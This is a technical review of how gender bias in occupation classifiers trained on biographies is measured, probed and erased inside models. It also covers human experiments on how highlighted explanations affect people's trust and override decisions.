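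The experiment is good evidence that a classifier can learn to depend on gender, but several features of its design make that dependence stronger than it would normally be. Grunenwald and colleagues describe the association as naturally occurring, yet they set its strength by resampling. They also gave a random 25% of the training texts the wrong occupation to make gender a more competitive clue. If the two training sets are equally large, always predicting the true occupation would match 75% of the resulting labels, while predicting from gender alone would match about 70%. Without the false labels, the figures would be 100% and 89.5%.

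In a further test with six occupations and a single training run, a classifier trained in the ordinary way still scored 70.6% on the reversed data, compared with 89.7% on data resembling the training sets. Only 25.6% of its predictions followed the misleading gender clue.

The names and pronouns also stayed in the text, so the low accuracies can't show whether the classifiers used gender words, proxies or both. Running the same test on scrubbed biographies would isolate the effect of the proxies.

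### Gaps without gender words, and gender words without gaps

Large language models have not made unequal predictions disappear, but the figures for them need careful reading. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, had 16 open models with up to 9 billion parameters predict the occupations in 30,000 of the biographies. They report a gender gap for each model, ranging from 13.3 to 28.7 percentage points. This is not a true positive rate gap. It is the total variation distance between the occupations that a model predicts for women and those it predicts for men:

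TV = ½ Σ_y | P(ŷ = y | woman) − P(ŷ = y | man) |

The formula doesn't use the true occupations. Women and men in the dataset have different jobs, so even a classifier that made no mistakes would have a gap. A classifier that always answered "professor" would have a gap of zero and be right about 30% of the time. SmolLM2-1.7B had the smallest gap but was right only 28.7% of the time, while Gemma2-9B, the most accurate model, was right 74.6% of the time and had a gap of 23.5 points. Comparing true positive rates for men and women in the same occupation would show whether the models treat them differently, and a swap test would show whether the models use gender words.

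Those two tests can disagree. Suppose a classifier ignores gender words and predicts "surgeon" whenever a biography contains the word "operations", which occurs in the biographies of 70% of male surgeons and 55% of female ones. Swapping gender words never changes its predictions, so it satisfies the weak rule, but its true positive rate gap is −15 points.

Suppose another classifier recognises 60 out of 100 female surgeons and 60 out of 100 male ones. When a tester changes the women's gender words to male ones, the classifier misses 10 of the women it had recognised and recognises 10 it had missed. Its answers for 20 of the 100 women therefore depended on the gender words, even though it has no gap between women and men.

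De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly infer from attention weights that a network can use gender information without producing a gap. In occupations with little or no gap, their network trained on scrubbed text still gave weight to "women". The inference is logically correct, but attention to "women" is only weak evidence that the network used gender in those occupations.

The separate thresholds that Cheng and Mackey tested violate anti-classification more clearly, because they reduce the gap to zero by using each person's gender. With a threshold of 0.35 for women and 0.5 for men, a woman and a man with identical scrubbed biographies that score 0.4 get different answers.

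## Testing for use of gender inside the model

A neural occupation classifier condenses a biography into one vector of numbers, *h*, before it chooses an occupation. "She", "Nancy", "husband" and the name of a women's college may all shift this vector in the same direction. An analyst who finds that direction can measure and alter the gender information from all these words at once, without listing them.

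Internal tests are broader than a swap test because they check for any use of gender, whether it comes from gender words or proxies.

### Reading gender from the model's numbers

A probe is a small second classifier. The analyst runs many biographies through the trained network, stores the vector *h* for each, and trains the probe to predict the subject's gender from *h*. The network itself stays the same. A linear probe computes

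s = r·h + c

where r·h means multiplying each number in *h* by a weight from the list *r* and adding up the results, and *c* is a constant. The probe predicts "woman" if *s* is positive, so *r* is the direction that separates women from men.

High accuracy on new biographies shows that the network represents gender, not that it uses gender to choose an occupation.

With biographies, a probe could guess gender fairly well even from a network that represented only occupation, because gender and occupation are correlated. For example, 9% of the nurses in the dataset are men, so guessing "woman" for every nurse is right 91% of the time. In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) therefore compare gender predictions with the accuracy of the best guess from occupation alone, which is a fairer baseline than 50%.

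### Erasing the gender direction

To test for use, the analyst removes the gender direction from *h* and runs the rest of the classifier again:

h′ = h − (r·h / r·r) · r

This operation, a projection, subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *r*. One projection is rarely enough, because a new probe can often detect gender along another direction. Iterative nullspace projection trains a new probe after each removal and removes that probe's direction too, until no linear probe can detect gender.

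Whether this changes the prediction depends on the last layer. Let w₁ and w₂ be its weights for two occupations, and let u = w₁ − w₂. The difference between their logits is u·h, and erasing *r* changes it by

−(u·r)(r·h) / (r·r)

This change is zero whenever u·r is zero, however well a probe can read gender from r·h.

Suppose *h* has two numbers, the first describing a person's work and the second their gender. One biography has h = (−1, 1), and the weights for "paralegal" minus those for "attorney" are u = (1, 3). The logit difference is u · h = 2, so paralegal gets 88% of the probability that the two occupations share. Setting the second number to zero erases gender, which lowers the difference to −1 and paralegal's share to 27%. If u were (1, 0), a probe would find gender just as easily, but erasing it would not change the logit difference.

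### Why paralegal rather than attorney

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, used erasure to examine why a classifier chose one occupation rather than a particular alternative. They trained RoBERTa on 27 of the 28 occupations, leaving out "model" because its labels were inconsistent. The classifier's accuracy was 87.5%.

After erasing gender, they kept only the part of the vector that distinguishes the two occupations:

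C(h) = (u·h / u·u) · u

This second projection leaves the difference between the two logits unchanged and discards whatever supports both occupations equally. They then measured

δ = p₁/(p₁ + p₂) − q₁/(q₁ + q₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the original probabilities of the predicted occupation and the alternative, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities after the intervention. These pairs had the largest effects:

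| Predicted occupation (men) | Alternative (men) | δ | Occupation favoured by the male direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal (9%) | Attorney (62%) | 0.804 | Attorney |
| Professor (55%) | Teacher (41%) | 0.225 | Professor |
| Accountant (63%) | Psychologist (37%) | 0.108 | Accountant |
| Nurse (9%) | Physician (47%) | 0.084 | Physician |
| Teacher (41%) | Poet (53%) | 0.072 | Poet |

The figure of 0.804 means that paralegal's share of the combined probability of paralegal and attorney changed by about 80 percentage points. Paralegal was the predicted occupation, so its share started above 50% and must have fallen, since it could not have risen by 80 points. After the erasure, its share was therefore below 20%, and the classifier would usually have rated attorney as more likely.

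The sign of δ doesn't show which gender favours which occupation. Jacovi and colleagues determined that separately, from the angle between *u* and the gender direction. In all five pairs, the male direction favoured the occupation with the larger share of men.

The figure does not mean that 80% of paralegal predictions depend on gender words. Masking only names and pronouns in the text lowered paralegal's share against attorney by 10.5 points and nurse's share against physician by 3.5. For people whom the classifier labelled attorneys, masking raised attorney's share against paralegal by only 0.2 points.

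Proxies, which remain in the text after masking, probably account for some of the difference between 80 and 10.5 points. But the erasure may also have removed information about the work itself. Women make up 91% of the paralegals and 38% of the attorneys, so a direction that separates supporting a legal case from arguing it also helps a probe predict gender. Repeated projections can remove such directions along with the ones that represent gender. Training the probes on equal numbers of women and men from each occupation would reduce this problem, because a direction that only separated occupations would no longer predict gender.

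A small effect would be hard to interpret too. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and only at the last layer. If earlier layers have already used "she" as evidence for "paralegal", the vector may store the result as information about occupation, and erasing gender later would not remove it. Jacovi and colleagues say that an unchanged prediction shows only that the final layer did not use the concept.

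### Splitting the vector into concepts

Instead of starting with gender, an analyst can split the vectors into a few recurring patterns and check afterwards which ones involve gender. Jourdan and colleagues did this for four language models trained on about 440,000 biographies. They arranged the final vectors in a table *A*, with one row per biography, and approximated it as a product:

A ≈ UW

Each of the 20 rows of *W* is a direction, called a concept, and *U* records how strongly each biography expresses each concept. The decomposition uses no gender labels. A single concept can respond to both "she" and "his", with a positive value for one and a negative value for the other.

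The team then trained one classifier to predict gender from the vectors and compared it with the one that predicts occupation. For each classifier they computed every concept's total Sobol index, a measure of importance:

S_i = E[Var(output when only concept i varies)] / Var(output)

The numerator is the variation in the output that remains when all the other concepts are fixed, averaged over their possible values. The team removed concepts in order, starting with those most important for gender relative to occupation, and trained a new occupation classifier on what was left.

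Removing concepts made gender harder to predict while keeping occupation accuracy high, and the trade-off was better than when gender words were deleted before training. Removal also worked against a two-layer neural network, which could still recover gender after two established erasure methods, LEACE and RLACE, had hidden it from linear classifiers. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, worked best of the three decompositions tried.

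This is good evidence about how to hide gender, but weak evidence about whether the original classifier used it. The ranking favours removing concepts that matter little for occupation, so their removal should hardly affect occupation accuracy. Concepts that matter for both gender and occupation are more likely to contribute to bias, but the procedure tends to remove them last. Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts contain both kinds of information and can't be separated cleanly. They also argue that no model can recover what they have removed, which is true of the deleted directions, but the remaining concepts may still indicate gender.

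In *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing use, because they removed a concept and checked the same classifier's predictions. They decomposed the vectors of biographies that BERT had labelled as physicians into concepts. The concept most important to BERT's uncertain predictions responded to female pronouns, but also to phrases such as "co-founder" and "sleep medicine specialist", and its correlation with gender was 0.3.

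Removing this concept changed some predictions, mostly for professors and chiropractors whom BERT had wrongly labelled as physicians. A measure of equalised odds, which compares true and false positive rates between genders, improved by 0.0027. Correcting every false physician label would have improved it by 0.0069. Because the concept also covers professional terms, these effects can't be attributed to gender alone.

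### Sparse features and the SHIFT experiment

A decomposition into 20 concepts forces many kinds of information to share a direction. Sparse autoencoders allow far more directions but use only a few of them for any one text. They approximate an internal vector *x* as

x = Σ_i f_i(x) · v_i + b + ε(x)

Each v_i is a direction called a feature, f_i(x) is its strength, b is a constant and ε(x) is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training reduces this error while penalising large strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers hope that each feature will then have a meaning people can recognise.

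In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features to remove a gender bias from a classifier. They built the classifier on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses. Because gender and profession coincided completely in this data, the labels did not indicate which one the classifier should learn.

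Their method, SHIFT, first finds the features that affect the classifier's output. The effect of a feature *a* on a measure *m* of the output is

IE = m(x with a set to 0) − m(x)

Computing this separately for every feature would take too long, so the team estimated it with a version of integrated gradients. This left 67 features. For each one, they looked at the texts that activated it most strongly and the words whose probabilities changed when they removed it. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language in women's biographies, and set all 55 to zero.

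The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The researchers measured how often the classifier's answers matched the true professions (profession accuracy) and how often they matched the answers that gender alone would give (gender accuracy). The last column below shows accuracy on female professors and male nurses, the two groups for which gender alone would give the wrong answer. It is calculated as profession accuracy minus gender accuracy plus 50 points.

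| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group | Female professors and male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 24.5% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 84.5% |
| After further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 93.6% |

The original classifier misclassified about three quarters of the female professors and male nurses. Removing the features corrected most of these errors, which is strong evidence that the classifier had been using those features. Further training on the same unbalanced biographies brought its performance close to that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

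The experiment shows that this kind of test can find a large, deliberately created bias. It is weaker evidence that the test would work on an ordinary occupation classifier, whose training data contain many exceptions to the gender pattern. The experiment also does not separate gender words from proxies, since a feature for female-associated language may respond to both. Running a swap test before and after the removal would show how much of the change involved gender words.

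The method also depends on human judgement, which was good in this case. When the team instead used the balanced labels to choose the 55 features with the largest measured effect on gender accuracy, profession accuracy was the same 88.5% and gender accuracy was 54.3%. But irrelevant features were fairly easy to recognise because professors and nurses do very different work. A feature that responds to pregnancy would be harder to judge in a classifier that has to identify obstetricians. The team couldn't apply the method to individual neurons, the model's own units, because essentially none of them had a recognisable meaning.

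The available features also depend on the autoencoder. The autoencoders Marks and colleagues trained left 1–15% of the variation in the internal vectors unexplained, and any gender information in that part would have no feature to inspect. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) maps a Pythia-70M biography classifier twice, once with a general autoencoder and once with one specialised for rarer concepts. A gender feature would be more credible if two such maps agreed on it.

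An autoencoder may also fail to produce a separate gender feature. In *GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold (2025) avoid this by specifying the feature in advance. They take sentences such as "Alice explained the vision as best she could" and calculate how training would adjust the model's weights to make "she" more likely, then do the same for "he". The difference between the two sets of adjustments isolates those related to gender. A small network learns to compress each sentence's adjustments into a single number and to turn that number back into a change in the weights.

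For four BERT-type models, this number was usually close to 1 for one gender and −1 for the other, and it separated the two genders almost perfectly. That result alone is a form of probing, but using the number to change the weights is an intervention. The change affects the model on every text, not just one biography.

### Recognising gender and stereotyping by gender

A language model needs some knowledge of gender to write correct English. For example, it must know that "the woman" goes with "she". If the model uses the same components to assume that a nurse is a woman, removing the stereotype will also damage that knowledge. Two recent studies reach different conclusions about whether this happens.

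In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) prompted Gemma-2-9B to label first names and professions as male or female. For professions, they counted any departure from an even split between the genders as bias. They then removed the sparse features that most influenced the labels for names. Bias for professions fell by 6.1%, while accuracy on names rose by 0.8%. They concluded that stereotyping and recognition rely on independent mechanisms.

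The evidence for that is rather weak, because about 94% of the measured bias remained, and an intervention that does very little will also do little harm. Most professions showed no change, and the improvement came from a few, such as cook, CEO and supervisor. The features were also hard to interpret. The most influential ones responded mainly to formal language and technical terms, not to explicit mentions of a demographic group.

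Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, found much more overlap between factual and stereotyped gender in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. They compared factual prompts, such as "The woman is nice, isn't", with stereotyped ones, such as "The nurse is nice, isn't". For each type, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of components and connections that reproduces at least 80% of the model's behaviour. A circuit found for inferring gender from stereotypes also fully reproduced the model's performance at inferring gender from pronouns.

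They then switched off the neurons most responsible for stereotyped gender predictions. In Llama, the average probabilities changed as follows:

| Neurons switched off | Stereotyped prompts, expected gender | Stereotyped prompts, neutral word | Factual prompts, expected gender | Factual prompts, neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.7% | 3.4% | 91.5% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 63.6% | 10.0% | 90.1% | 2.0% |
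| 50 | 47.0% | 29.2% | 79.9% | 7.8% |

With 50 neurons switched off, the model followed the stereotype less often, but it also gave "she" a lower probability when referring to a woman. On the stereotyped prompts, the probability of the opposite gender also fell, from 28.9% to 23.8%, so the lost probability went to neutral words such as "they". A benchmark that contained only stereotyped prompts would have counted this as an improvement, because it would not have measured the lower probability of "she" for women.

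The studies' results may differ partly because sparse features divide information more finely than neurons do. The studies also used different models and very different amounts of intervention, so they don't settle whether the two kinds of gender information can be separated. The question matters most for general-purpose language models, because a program that only assigns occupations can lose some information about pronouns without harm if its predictions stay accurate.

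### Turning an internal change back into text

A change to several hundred numbers is hard to interpret. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, make it readable by turning the altered vector back into a biography:

s′ = enc⁻¹(f(enc(s)))

Here *s* is the original text, enc is a language model that converts it into a vector, and *f* is the change to the vector. The inverse, enc⁻¹, is a second model that writes a text, compares that text's vector with the target, and revises the text several times.

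One method, MiMiC, shifts the vectors of one gender so that their average and spread match those of the other. It turned a biography of Barry Wax, a lawyer in Florida, into one of "Ms. Wax", whose areas of practice now included family law. When female biographies were changed to male, the share that five annotators read as describing a man rose from 3% to 82%. In the other direction, the share read as describing a woman rose from 10% to 86%.

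The rewritten texts show which words the encoder associates with gender. When gender was changed from male to female, "ms", "domestic" and "maternal" became more common, while "enterprise", "hardware" and "prof" became rarer. In doctors' biographies, "Ms." often replaced "Dr." To correct for mistakes in the inversion, the team compared these texts with biographies put through the same process with the vector unchanged.

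The correction is imperfect because the inversion sometimes changes numbers and places or paraphrases sentences. The encoder was a general-purpose text model, not an occupation classifier, so the word lists show what that encoder links to gender, and a classifier might use none of it. Giving both versions to a classifier would test its response to a broader change than swapping pronouns. However, some of the new text describes different work, which can legitimately change the predicted occupation.

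The rewritten biographies were useful as training data. A RoBERTa-based classifier trained on the originals had a root-mean-square true positive rate gap of 14.27 points across occupations. Removing gender words reduced the gap to 11.22 points. Adding biographies from MiMiC+, a stronger version of the change, to the originals reduced it to 10.59 points, while accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 85.8%.

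### States that no text would produce

Avitan and colleagues used LEACE to erase the linear gender signal from vectors of women's biographies, then turned the vectors back into text. Annotators read 66% of the resulting biographies as male, 26% as female and only 8% as unclear. The model that turned the vectors into text may have added a gender itself, but the result still suggests that erasing the linear gender signal does not necessarily make a vector act as gender-neutral.

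Setting parts of a network to zero raises a similar problem. A neuron may rarely take the value zero, so the output may change because the network is in an unusual state rather than because it has lost gender information. Shan and Mueller argue that zero is a more sensible value for sparse features, which are inactive in most texts. But a biography full of "she" and "her" would normally activate some gender features, so setting all of them to zero can still create a combination of activations that no real text produces.

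In one of their own tests, on the education that different jobs require, removing influential features made the model answer "Bachelor's degree" far too often and raised its bias on the task by 75.5%. An analyst who saw only that the answers had changed might conclude that the features contained the bias.

Copying values from a real text avoids part of the problem. Marks and colleagues describe this technique for pairs of inputs, which they used to study grammar:

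IE = m(x with a set to its value in x′) − m(x)

In a gender test, *x* could be a biography with "she" and *x′* the same biography with "he". The analyst would run the classifier on both, copy one feature's value from the second run into the first, and measure how much the prediction changes. Each copied value comes from a real text, but mixing values from two runs can create an unusual state. Copying the whole final vector would reproduce the result of the swap test exactly, while copying smaller parts would show where in the network the effect of the swapped words arises. Like the swap test, this version needs a list of words to swap.

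## How people act on highlighted gender words

Recruiters who use a text classifier rarely test it themselves. They may see a recommendation with some words highlighted and have to decide whether to follow it. Advocates of explanations hope that a highlighted "she" will help recruiters notice a biased recommendation and correct it. For this to work, recruiters must recognise that the classifier used gender and make a better decision as a result.

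### Professor or teacher

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested how people act on highlighted gender words, using biographies from the dataset of De-Arteaga and colleagues. They recruited 600 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each participant read 14 biographies, saw a classifier's recommendation for each, and decided whether the person was a professor or a teacher. Participants earned a £0.05 bonus for each correct answer.

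The team randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group saw only the recommendations. The other two also saw highlights from LIME. Words that pointed to "professor" were blue and words that pointed to "teacher" were orange, with stronger colours for more influential words.

The two groups with highlights each saw the output of a different classifier. One classifier could use only 543 task-relevant words, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd", and the other only the 214 words that best predicted gender. This second list goes well beyond names, pronouns and titles to include words such as "husband", "dance" and "engineering". The team chose biographies on which the two classifiers agreed, so all participants received the same 14 recommendations.

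Eight of the 14 recommendations were correct. The six errors all fitted a stereotype, as the system labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. The correct recommendations included one female professor and one male teacher, so that participants would not think the system always relied on gender.

After the task, participants who had seen highlights rated three statements from 1 to 5: that the system's procedures were free of bias, that the procedures upheld ethical standards, and that it was fair to consider the highlighted words. They did recognise a problem when the highlights fell on gendered words, giving an average rating of 2.54, compared with 3.53 for task-relevant highlights.

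### More overrides, but no better ones

An override is a decision that goes against the recommendation. It can correct a mistake or spoil a correct answer. Schoeffer and colleagues report both kinds as shares of all decisions:

| Highlighted words | All overrides | Mistakes corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 25.0% | 15.5% | 59.5% |
| Task-relevant | 39.0% | 23.0% | 16.0% | 56.9% |
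| Gendered | 43.5% | 25.7% | 17.8% | 58.0% |

(The figures add up only if they leave out the two recommendations that went against the stereotype. The system was right about half of the remaining 12 biographies.)

Participants overrode the system 4.5 percentage points more often when it highlighted gendered words than when it highlighted task-relevant ones. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas, Gallaga attributes this to suspicion of gender bias. Gendered highlights increased overrides by 3.1 points compared with no highlights, but this difference was not statistically significant.

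The additional overrides did not make the decisions more accurate. In each of the two groups with highlights, about 59% of overrides corrected a mistake, compared with 62% in the group without them. Overall accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount among the three groups.

This makes sense, because a highlighted "she" is evidence about what the classifier used, not about the person's job. A classifier can use a pronoun and still be right. Suppose a reader overrides a share *q* of recommendations without regard to whether they are correct, and the system is right with probability *p*. With two possible answers, the reader's accuracy is

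p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p)

If *p* is 0.5, as it was for these 12 biographies, the reader is right half the time whatever *q* is. If *p* is 0.8, raising *q* from 39.0% to 43.5% lowers the reader's accuracy from 56.6% to 53.9%. Real participants did better than this reader because they also used the text. Still, distrust that doesn't help readers find the errors would probably reduce their accuracy more with a more accurate system than it did here.

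Participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, and those who gave the highest overrode 31%. In the group with gendered highlights, where the team examined this in detail, participants who gave lower ratings overrode more wrong recommendations and more correct ones, in about the same proportion. Participants rated fairness after the task, so some may have rated the system unfair because they had often disagreed with it.

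### How the error gap can shrink without better decisions

Although accuracy didn't improve, the errors became more evenly distributed between women and men. The table shows how often participants chose the wrong occupation:

| Highlighted words | Male professors | Female professors | Gap | Male teachers | Female teachers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 41.3% | 19.3 | 58.9% | 39.9% | 19.0 |
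| Task-relevant | 17.0% | 41.1% | 24.1 | 67.0% | 47.1% | 19.9 |
| Gendered | 26.9% | 36.6% | 9.7 | 60.4% | 44.2% | 16.2 |

Compared with no highlights, highlighting gendered words halved the gap between participants' error rates for female and male professors. Participants misjudged fewer female professors but more male ones, and the average of the two error rates stayed at about 32%. The gap for teachers shrank because errors about women rose more than errors about men. Participants became no better at telling professors from teachers, although an auditor who looked only at the gaps would see an improvement.

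Some people may still prefer the more even distribution, especially if being mistaken for a teacher would make a professor lose a job opportunity. But that distribution came from readers' general reluctance to accept stereotyped recommendations, whether or not they were correct. The experiment also included no female teachers whom the system had labelled professors and no male professors it had labelled teachers, so it can't show how readers would have handled those errors.

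When the highlights marked task-relevant words instead, participants accepted the system's stereotyped mistake about male teachers 67.0% of the time, compared with 58.9% without highlights. The highlighted words looked like sensible reasons for the recommendation.

Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that these highlights reinforced stereotypes, but this fits the results for men better than those for women. Participants also overrode more correct "teacher" recommendations for women, which goes against the stereotype. Across the 12 biographies, "professor" answers rose by 6.5 points for men and 3.7 points for women, so a general shift towards "professor", stronger for men, would also explain the figures.

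### Asking readers to look for bias

Wang and colleagues gave six annotators a different task in a small study of toxicity predictions. They selected 48 comments that mentioned race, half correctly labelled by BERT and half by Qwen3-4B. For each comment, an annotator first judged whether the text was toxic, then saw three explanations of the classifier's prediction. The annotator rated from 1 to 5 how easy each explanation was to interpret and how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias or stereotypes.

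The team then checked whether annotators saw more bias in the predictions with higher individual unfairness, the swap measure described earlier.

| Explanation | Correlation with swap effect | Ease of interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, sign ignored | 0.433 | 2.920 |
| Attention | 0.402 | 2.256 |
| Occlusion | 0.342 | 2.780 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.254 | 2.518 |
| Input times gradient, L2 norm | 0.123 | 3.179 |
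| Input times gradient, mean | −0.078 | 2.439 |

The best explanations gave readers some useful information about reliance, but even a correlation of 0.433 leaves about 81% of the variation unexplained. The explanation that annotators found easiest to interpret was one of the least useful for detecting bias, and with only 48 comments, its correlation is hard to distinguish from zero. Four of the six annotators said that unsigned explanations helped them more. The signed and unsigned versions of occlusion highlight the same words with the same strength, so the sign may have distracted people from how much a word mattered.

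This result is more favourable than Schoeffer and colleagues' result, mainly because the annotators had an easier question. They judged whether a prediction depended on race, and a highlighted word for a racial group is direct evidence about that. Participants in the biography experiment had to work out someone's occupation, and the highlights revealed little about it. The annotation study also measured success by the swap effect, which some of these attribution scores predict even when no person is involved.

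The study by Wang and colleagues also lacks a comparison with annotators who saw no explanation. For some comments, annotators may expect a biased prediction from the text alone, so the correlations don't show how much the explanations added. The study covered only race, and pronouns may be harder to judge because they appear in nearly every biography.

A company should treat auditing a classifier and recruiting with it as separate jobs. An auditor checks many predictions to see whether gender words change them, and can use highlights to choose cases for a swap test. A recruiter has to get one candidate's occupation right. An auditor can report that the classifier relied on "she" as a finding, but a recruiter can only take it as a reason to put less weight on the recommendation and reread the biography.

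### When the explanation contains no gender

Readers have more trouble when the bias works through a proxy for gender. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model the team had deliberately biased against women. The applicant profiles were tables of facts, not prose. Some listed the applicant's gender, and others listed a university, which could be a women's college. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each fact had counted for or against the applicant.

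The charts helped participants recognise unfairness when they showed gender itself, but not when they showed the applicant's university, which was a proxy for gender. One participant took the proxy as a judgement about education and agreed with a negative prediction because "The applicant didn't go to a good college".

In both versions, participants who saw charts accepted fewer women than those who didn't. This differs from the biography experiment, where gendered highlights led people to resist stereotyped recommendations, possibly because a biography gives readers their own evidence about someone's occupation. Loan repayment is hard to predict from a few facts, so people may rely more on the model's explanation.

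Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the model's acceptance rate for women was about 65% of its rate for men. Some also learned which colleges were mainly associated with women. In the university version, participants with both pieces of information were more likely to call the model unfair. Those who also had charts accepted more women relative to men than before. The information seems to have offset the harm from the charts, but their decisions were not significantly fairer than those of people who had received neither charts nor information.

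*When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) shows that people can easily miss a strong gender bias when the stated reasons sound legitimate. Participants chose between pairs of job candidates whose gender was visible only in photographs. Whenever a man and a woman competed, the supposed AI assistant recommended the same gender. Half of the groups also saw explanations, such as that the other candidate would have been recommended with a higher education score. These explanations mentioned only qualifications, although gender determined the recommendation.

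Only 8 of the 294 participants in the final analysis reported noticing a systematic bias. The question was optional and asked only whether they had noticed anything about the tool, so others may have suspected one without mentioning it. On average, participants followed the recommendations about 70% of the time.

The assistant's bias also affected later choices that participants made without it. In a subset of 130 people, those who had seen no explanations shifted towards the gender the assistant had favoured, while those who had seen explanations shifted away from it. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked resistance, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. The shift away from the favoured gender also doesn't make decisions fair, because it replaces one gender preference with another.

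### What to tell the reader

A highlighted pronoun should come with the result of a swap test, because the highlight alone doesn't show whether the word's gender mattered. For example, a note could show that changing all the gender words from female to male lowers the probability of "teacher" from 0.62 to 0.45 and changes the recommendation to "professor".

The note should also make clear that this doesn't settle the person's occupation. The recruiter should look for evidence in the rest of the biography, such as a university post or a school. It would help to add the system's rate of each kind of error for women and men, measured on people whose occupations are known. Schoeffer and colleagues similarly propose giving decision makers direct information about a system's fairness. None of these experiments tested such a note, so a company should check that it improves decisions before relying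 on it.

The software should not present a lack of highlighted gender words as a sign of fairness. The classifier may use proxies for gender, or the display may show only a few top words and omit a pronoun that still changes the result. If the developer knows of a proxy, they should name it in the display and explain its link to gender, since the loan experiment suggests that readers often won't see the link themselves.

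People can overestimate how fair a classifier is even when it really does ignore gender words. In the biography experiment, participants rated the classifier with task-relevant highlights almost a full point fairer than the one with gendered highlights. The first classifier did satisfy anti-classification, but both had made the same six stereotyped mistakes about the same six people.
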